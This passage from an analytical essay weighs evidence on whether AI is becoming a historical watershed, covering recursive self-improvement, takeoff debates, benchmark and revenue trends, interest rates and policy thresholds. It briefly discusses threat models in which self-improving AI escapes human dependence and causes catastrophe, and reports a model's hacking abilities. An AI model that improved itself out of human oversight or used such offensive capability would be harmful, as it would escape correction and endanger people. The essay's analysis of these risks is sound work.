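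Like Danto's argument about historical significance, this allows a good estimate well before anyone can be certain. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, failing to recognise AGI on the day it arrived would do little harm. Governments and businesses would have decades to notice the change and respond, and people in the first industries affected would probably notice it first.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to Thompson, makes an exception for deliberate harm, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal with a new tool for finding software flaws could use it the same day. The paper favours strengthening defences, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find their own flaws first, over restricting AI models that rivals could match within months. Under either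 policy, a government that waited for productivity figures to show that AI mattered would be too late to prevent such attacks.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The main argument for an abrupt change is that AI could help build better AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. It would work as follows:

1. A company uses an AI system to do some of the research for the next one.
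2. The next system is better at research.
3. It therefore does more of the work, or does it faster, and its own successor arrives sooner.
4. The cycle repeats, with people contributing less each time.

In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI systems will be able to design their successors autonomously by December 2028. He compares this to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without outside technology. Thompson reports that Clark has put the chance of self-improvement by 2028 at 60 per cent.

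The cycle need not speed up. Suppose that each time AI doubles in ability, research goes *s* times as fast, but the next doubling takes *h* times as much work because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × *h* ÷ *s*

If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

| *h* ÷ *s* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
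|---|---|---|---|
| **0.75** | 9 months | 7 months | 3.8 years |
| **1** | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| **1.25** | 15 months | 19 months | 33 years |

When *h* ÷ *s* is 0.75, the formula allows infinitely many doublings within four years, much as Roodman's equation projects infinite output around 2047. In practice, researchers would run out of something first, such as electricity or ideas.

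A bottleneck can make the cycle fade even if it starts by speeding up. Suppose that 80 per cent of research time goes on thinking and programming, which AI does twice as fast after each doubling, and the other 20 per cent goes on experiments that AI cannot speed up. The first doubling then cuts research time to 60 per cent of its original length, and even infinitely fast AI could cut it only to 20 per cent. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the first six take about 12, 11, 11, 12, 15 and 20 months. Without the bottleneck, the second would have taken 9 months instead of 11, a difference that an observer could easily put down to luck.

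Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks of this kind. AI researchers may need data that they can collect only by dealing with people and the physical world, and computing power is expensive. Researchers also concentrate on popular ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas gain recognition less easily in fields that publish more papers. If AI produced thousands of additional papers, progress might therefore not increase in proportion.

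Clark's printer has no such bottlenecks, because he assumes it needs no outside technology. His account of his own company is more informative, though he has an obvious interest in its success. When he returned from paternity leave in February 2026, some colleagues had stopped writing code and were supervising an AI system that wrote it. This sped up coding, but the company had to put more effort into checking the output, which became the new bottleneck. Clark says that people often slow the systems down. The cycle could continue if AI learned to check its own work reliably, but it would slow if people had to keep checking it.

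The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce AI capable enough to overcome the limits they describe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that many of those limits lie outside the AI system, in laws and organisations, so a better design cannot remove them. They say self-improvement is not central to their disagreement with the other camp, but admit they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. In a talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called their approach correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", but the other camp's main claim is that a discontinuity is coming.

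People inside the companies would be best placed to recognise such a change. They could time successive improvements of the same size, much as Fermi's team measured *k* while building the first reactor. The ratio *s* ÷ *h* is similar to *k*, because the process speeds up if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. But in the fastest case in the table, the second doubling is the first to come early, and the tenth ends only about two years after the second. Outsiders would have less time, unless the companies published their measurements promptly.

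Agreeing in advance on what to look for would also help. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends that anyone predicting a sudden change name the milestone they expect to cause it, such as the full automation of AI research. This is a better milestone than AGI because a company could at least check whether its researchers were still contributing anything.

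### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuous change

In 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether powerful AI would arrive continuously or in a jump. Both thought AI could transform the world within a few years once it became capable enough. Christiano had earlier suggested defining the continuous view as the prediction that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

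To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year. At its recent growth rate of about 3 per cent, doubling takes about 23 years. AI researchers nevertheless called Christiano's prediction a "slow takeoff" because the alternative was faster still, though the name alone might suggest that there would be decades to prepare.

Continuous growth can overwhelm people when most of it comes near the end. Something that doubles at a steady rate never jumps, but five doublings before it reaches full size, it is only 3 per cent of that size. Clark gives the example of COVID-19, which spread exponentially while governments responded too late. AI could similarly seem unimportant to most people until shortly before it affects everyone.

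Christiano's argument for continuity was partly about incentives. A technology usually takes a lot of work to become valuable, and when the potential rewards are large, many people do that work early. The Wright brothers had few competitors because the first aeroplanes were worth little. The industry grew as aeroplanes improved, so the aeroplanes that changed the world were later, better ones. Christiano expected powerful AI to come after slightly weaker AI that was already making a lot of money.

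Yudkowsky thought a small group could sometimes find an important idea that everyone else had missed, and that more spending would not always have produced a weaker version first. He also expected economic output to stay close to its trend until very late. In much of the economy, such as housebuilding and medicine, regulations and established businesses can prevent a better technology from having much effect. AI might therefore become very good at science without greatly raising output. Once it could do its own research and build its own technology, it would no longer need those industries to cooperate, and its first enormous effect on the world might be a catastrophe.

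Yudkowsky makes similar predictions to Narayanan and Kapoor about economic growth in the near future, and for similar reasons, although they disagree about nearly everything that happens later. Thompson notes that American growth was still average in May 2026, as both sides would expect, so the growth figures give almost no reason to prefer either view. They would be better evidence against someone who expected growth to have taken off already.

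If Christiano is right, the change will be easy to recognise. Statisticians would need only about a year of data to detect a rise in growth from 3 to 19 per cent. That would leave up to three years before the economy first doubled in a single year, which is little time for governments to agree on new laws and put them into effect. If Yudkowsky is right, there will be no warning in output figures, and people will have to rely on evidence from inside AI companies or act without agreement, as he urged in his argument about fire alarms.

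### Fisher and Severini on the role of history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different views of the history of technology. It distinguishes "transformationalists", who think AI is likely or certain to transform society, from "skeptics", who doubt that it can. The two sides differ over whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long run.

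Fisher and Severini's leading example of a transformationalist who thinks the outcome is certain is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but thinks a new one then takes over and rises more steeply, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s. Fisher and Severini also mention another of Henry Adams's forecasts, that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on past technologies that spread slowly and then levelled off, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's.

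The 2021 debate supports Fisher and Severini. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who took part, argued, roughly, that if one technology in 20 had an immediate and enormous effect, people should start with a 5 per cent chance that AI will, and raise it only if AI differs from other technologies in some relevant way. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that steam engines and telescopes were the wrong comparison, because human intelligence had already taken over the world and a machine with similar abilities might do so too. They disagreed about which past events to count, and neither was relying on a fact about AI systems that the other did not know.

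History can supply a starting probability, but evidence about the systems should then change it. Fisher and Severini are right that examining an AI program cannot show whether electricity or human evolution is the better comparison. But people can measure whether present systems are making AI research faster. Kurzweil's and Adams's curves give no information about *h* or *s*.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly invite the charge that they argue from history. They write in their guide that people should not become more sceptical of their view after a technical breakthrough, or more sympathetic to it after a disappointing new model. This is consistent, since their claim is mainly about how slowly organisations change. It would be a serious weakness, but they also name findings that would count against their view.

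### Findings that should change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits forecasters more than lack of intelligence does. If AI took a clear and lasting lead over the best human teams, it would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had underestimated what greater ability can achieve.

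According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This test is closer to the centre of his argument, because he thinks developers have to adapt AI separately to each kind of work. An assistant that reliably handled unfamiliar tasks would greatly reduce the delay this causes. It would not show that hospitals and other cautious organisations could reorganise themselves in two years, so he would have even more reason to change his mind if they began to do that.

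People who expect self-improvement should change their minds if AI takes over most AI research and progress does not speed up. Companies would need to account for spending, because a company that doubles its computing power may advance faster even if its AI contributes nothing. It would be most useful to compare how long equal improvements take with the same computing power and number of staff. If that time held steady or grew while AI did more of the work, the self-improvement cycle would be weakening. If it kept shrinking, Narayanan and Kapoor would have reason to worry about their exception.

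Evidence against Yudkowsky's view is harder to identify, because he expects most things to look ordinary until very late. One good test is whether researchers can predict each new system's abilities from those of slightly weaker ones. If they could do so all the way to AI that matched the best human scientists, a jump would become much less likely. Shah expected that Bensinger, at least, would not change his mind even if powerful AI came from scaling up existing methods. But by Bayes' rule, if a sudden, unpredicted leap in ability would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, then each year of predictable progress must be at least slight evidence against it.

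## What signs would show that AI is a watershed, and what they show so far

AI systems improved so much during 2026 that people can already check some of these predictions. But a watershed requires a lasting change in society's course, so a better AI system is not one in itself, any more than the *Great Eastern* was. Evidence of such a change will probably arrive late. A new system affects test scores within days but may take years to affect national economic figures.

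### Test scores and the pace of progress

AI's score on a single test can rise sharply even if its abilities grow smoothly, because a test covers only a limited range of difficulty. A broad index that combines many tests should rise at a roughly constant rate if abilities grow smoothly, and change pace if they grow in bursts.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how fast a single score can rise. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released that October, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for a model from March 2026. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

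An S-shaped curve would produce much of this rise. The odds of solving a problem improved 12-fold in eight months, from 1 to 19 in July 2025 to about 1 to 1.6 in March 2026. At that rate, the score would have reached about 80 per cent by September. The actual score was well above that, so progress may have sped up, but Epoch had revised the level in the meantime, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

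The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary work, since it measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score. Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short on most projects, so it is not yet the out-of-the-box assistant that Narayanan said would change his mind, but such an assistant looks much closer than it did a year earlier.

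Epoch AI also maintains an index that puts many tests on one scale, and finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that answer directly. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a real change of pace by comparing eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then repeated the test with later data added. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for other models. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that did show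 acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier for companies to train models.

This is good evidence of a structural break in AI's abilities, at least in those subjects, and Epoch had it within 19 months. The size of the break is less certain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time for this length since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The implied growth rate rose from less than fivefold a year to nearly sevenfold, largely because the test had changed.

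### Two companies' internal figures

Public tests lag behind the models AI companies use themselves. In November 2026, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main finding, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing other evidence, METR estimated about twice the old rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

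From the released models alone, someone could still have argued that Anthropic's pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump in April. The unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected it.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those figures, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. In informal polls, however, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up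 one person's work does not speed up a whole company equally.

METR's estimate has weaknesses too. Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

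In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, described in iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its research, although AI wrote more than 75 per cent of its production code. People still had to correct about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

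But that is a rise of 30 per cent, and about six months of data may be too little to distinguish it from chance. It also matches the low end of what METR thought possible at Anthropic, so the two companies' figures conflict less than their conclusions do. Google's executives sounded more certain than its report. The week the report came out, co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was starting to enter recursive self-improvement. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Executives have commercial reasons to say this, so the index is better evidence.

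Even a doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic does not settle the argument about self-improvement. AI may have sped up research once, as unit drive sped up factories, in which case progress will continue at the new rate. If instead each system is speeding up work on the next, the pace should keep rising, to three times the old rate and beyond, without faster growth in computing power. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

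Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a research executive at Google, argues in Hindustan Times' *AGI isn't coming, it is already here* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived, and that people have not noticed because it came by a steady ramp with no "moment" to mark it. If he is right, waiting for an announcement would be pointless, but his claim depends on defining AGI by how general a system is rather than by what it has changed.

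### The Riemann hypothesis and Claude Mythos Preview

Two events in 2026 had definite dates. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean certified it as correct the next day, whereas the public took more than four years to believe that the Wright brothers had flown.

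The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will change mathematics less directly than its fame suggests, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had long been proving theorems that assume it. Those theorems now hold without the assumption.

The proof would be a watershed only if it permanently changed how mathematicians work, perhaps by leading them to leave most proofs to AI and concentrate on which questions to ask. That change may well happen, but it would probably have happened without this proof. OpenAI's models had helped to solve other long-standing problems by September, so another famous proof would have shown the same ability before long. Like 476, the usual date for the fall of the Western Roman Empire, the date of the proof may become a convenient marker for a change that took years.

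The other event has more practical consequences. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. On the combined score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

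AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress, so a seven-month jump would fall far short. But AI is progressing so fast that seven months can matter. The British government has estimated that AI's hacking abilities double every four months, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. At that rate, a model that arrives seven months early is more than three times as capable at hacking as expected. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

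It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported 2.4 times as many serious flaws in April as their 2025 average, and 3.6 times as many in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have searched much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

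Mythos Preview would count as a watershed only if it permanently changed software security. For example, companies might start repairing flaws within hours instead of weeks, or governments might insist on restricting every model with similar abilities. There would also have to be evidence that its seven-month lead over the trend mattered, since rival models would have caught up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was itself two or three months ahead of the trend.

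Mythos's greatest effect may have been on what people believed. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin suggests that people had been paying too little attention to AI and hacking, and that Mythos alerted them to a danger that already existed. He also points out that steady improvement can cause a sudden jump in practical effects, as when a task requires 50 correct steps in a row.

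### Output, jobs and investment

The economy has changed much less than the test results. Thompson reports that in May 2026 American unemployment was still below 5 per cent, and employment and pay were rising for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. These figures, like that spring's average growth, give little reason to prefer one forecast of AI's effects to another.

Employment can also rise in an occupation that a new technology will later destroy. The number of British handloom weavers grew for decades after Arkwright's invention, because cheap yarn gave them more to weave. Power looms then put most of them out of work. We can't tell from radiologists' wages in 2026 whether they are in a similar position or whether AI will make scans cheaper and leave plenty of work for people.

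AI companies' revenue responds sooner. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow 8-fold in 2026. He explains that this apparent acceleration could come from adding together two steady trends, since OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

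Suppose one company earns 9 units and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 unit and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. The same thing happens in Hanson's model of world output when a fast-growing sector overtakes a slow one. A true acceleration would require Anthropic, or some newer company, to keep growing as fast after it made up most of the total.

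As with cotton, AI's growth will take time to show in national figures. Suppose AI revenue equals 0.2 per cent of national output, quadruples every year, and consists entirely of new output. AI then adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth in the first year, which economists could easily miss among ordinary swings. It adds 2.4 points in the second year and nearly 10 in the third.

Investment could make AI look like a watershed when it isn't. A new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that such spending by the five largest cloud companies was growing faster than the cash coming in from their businesses, and that most had borrowed or raised money elsewhere,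 or were considering it. Their spending shows that they expect AI to be very valuable. To find out whether they are right, economists should look at productivity in the industries that buy AI, such as software.

### What interest rates imply

Bond prices might register a watershed before output does, because investors trade on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed looking at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what investors know.) In simplified form, they relied on this standard relationship:

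*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g* + *m*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *m* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. The constant *θ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

Suppose *ρ* is 1 per cent and *θ* is 1. If people expect 2 per cent growth and no catastrophe, the real interest rate should be about 3 per cent. If they expect AI to raise growth to 20 per cent, it should be 21 per cent. If they expect 2 per cent growth but a 10 per cent chance of extinction each year, it should be 13 per cent. People who expect to be far richer or to die have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. The method can therefore detect a belief that AI will transform the world, whether people expect it to bring rapid growth or extinction.

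In January 2023 the United States government could borrow for thirty years at a real interest rate of only about 1.5 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors did not expect AI to transform the world within that time. That was soon after the release of ChatGPT, so the rate does not reflect what investors have concluded from the progress since.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. It starts from chosen events, whereas Willard and colleagues used the price of greenbacks to identify the turning points of the Civil War. Long-term yields typically fell around the AI releases and stayed lower for weeks. By the formula above, this means that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or come to think extreme outcomes less likely.

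This is a strange response to better AI, but it has several possible explanations. Investors react to how a model compares with what they expected, so a good model can still disappoint them. Some may also have feared that AI would take their jobs or reduce the value of their businesses, and so saved more as a precaution. That would lower interest rates even if they expected the economy as a whole to boom.

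Chow's method faces other objections. A trader who expects extinction gains nothing from being right unless other investors come to agree in time for the trader to spend the profits. If only a few people expect AI to transform the world, they may not have enough money to move the market for government debt. Interest rates also respond to inflation, government borrowing and an ageing population. Cloud companies could push rates up by borrowing heavily for data centres, even if ordinary savers expected nothing extraordinary.

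Low real interest rates are decent evidence that most wealthy investors do not expect AI to bring a transformation. Their expectations are only weak evidence that none will happen, because investors can miss turning points. In 1914, London bond prices barely moved until the last week of July, when the First World War began.

### Setting thresholds in advance

Governments and companies have to make some decisions before these signs agree. But while nobody yet knows whose interests the figures will favour, they can still decide which figures would make them act. If they don't, they can explain away each new result, as people did after Deep Blue won at chess.

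Some AI companies already set thresholds for what their models can do. Google DeepMind defines levels of ability at which its models would need stronger safeguards. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that DeepMind listed both of its levels for AI-driven AI research as "not reached" by Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thought after reading it that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. A threshold is most useful if outsiders can tell for themselves whether a company has crossed it.

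A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued partly from how far its models were from automating research. METR (2026) objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR later found that the pace had doubled, which someone waiting for full automation would have ignored.

Written forecasts help show when expectations need revising. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction from early 2026 that, by the end of the year, the best model would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person 24 hours. Within weeks, the forecaster judged this too low. The mistake was obvious because the number was in writing, and it was a reason to expect faster progress.

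How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the net benefit of having acted if the watershed is real. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a watershed, *p*, is high enough that

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a watershed would do as much harm as a false alarm, people should act only when a watershed is more likely than not. A probability of 2 per cent is enough if missing it would do 50 times as much harm. By this rule, even the markings on the diplomats' cables, which were wrong about 98 per cent of the time, could have justified a minor precaution.

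Different responses therefore need different amounts of evidence. A hospital that learns to install security fixes within a day loses little if AI hacking turns out to be a smaller threat than expected, so it should not wait for proof. Banning the training of more capable models could delay useful medicines, so a government would need much better evidence before doing that, though it would also have to consider how much harder a ban would be to introduce later. It could prepare the inspectors and legal powers first, which would risk far less.

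The choice of statistic matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a government decided to rewrite its tax system once American productivity growth averaged more than 5 per cent over two years. If growth normally averages 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance alone would produce such growth only about once in 400 years. Growth that high would therefore be a reliable sign that the economy had changed, but it would come too late for policies meant to prevent an accident inside an AI company. The government would need to base those policies on the pace of research itself, and agree in advance how to respond if, say, it reached three times the old rate.

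The companies now hold most of those figures. McCandlish defends removing them from METR's public report because competitors could learn from them how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a company can show figures to a government without publishing them, as banks do with their supervisors. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report.
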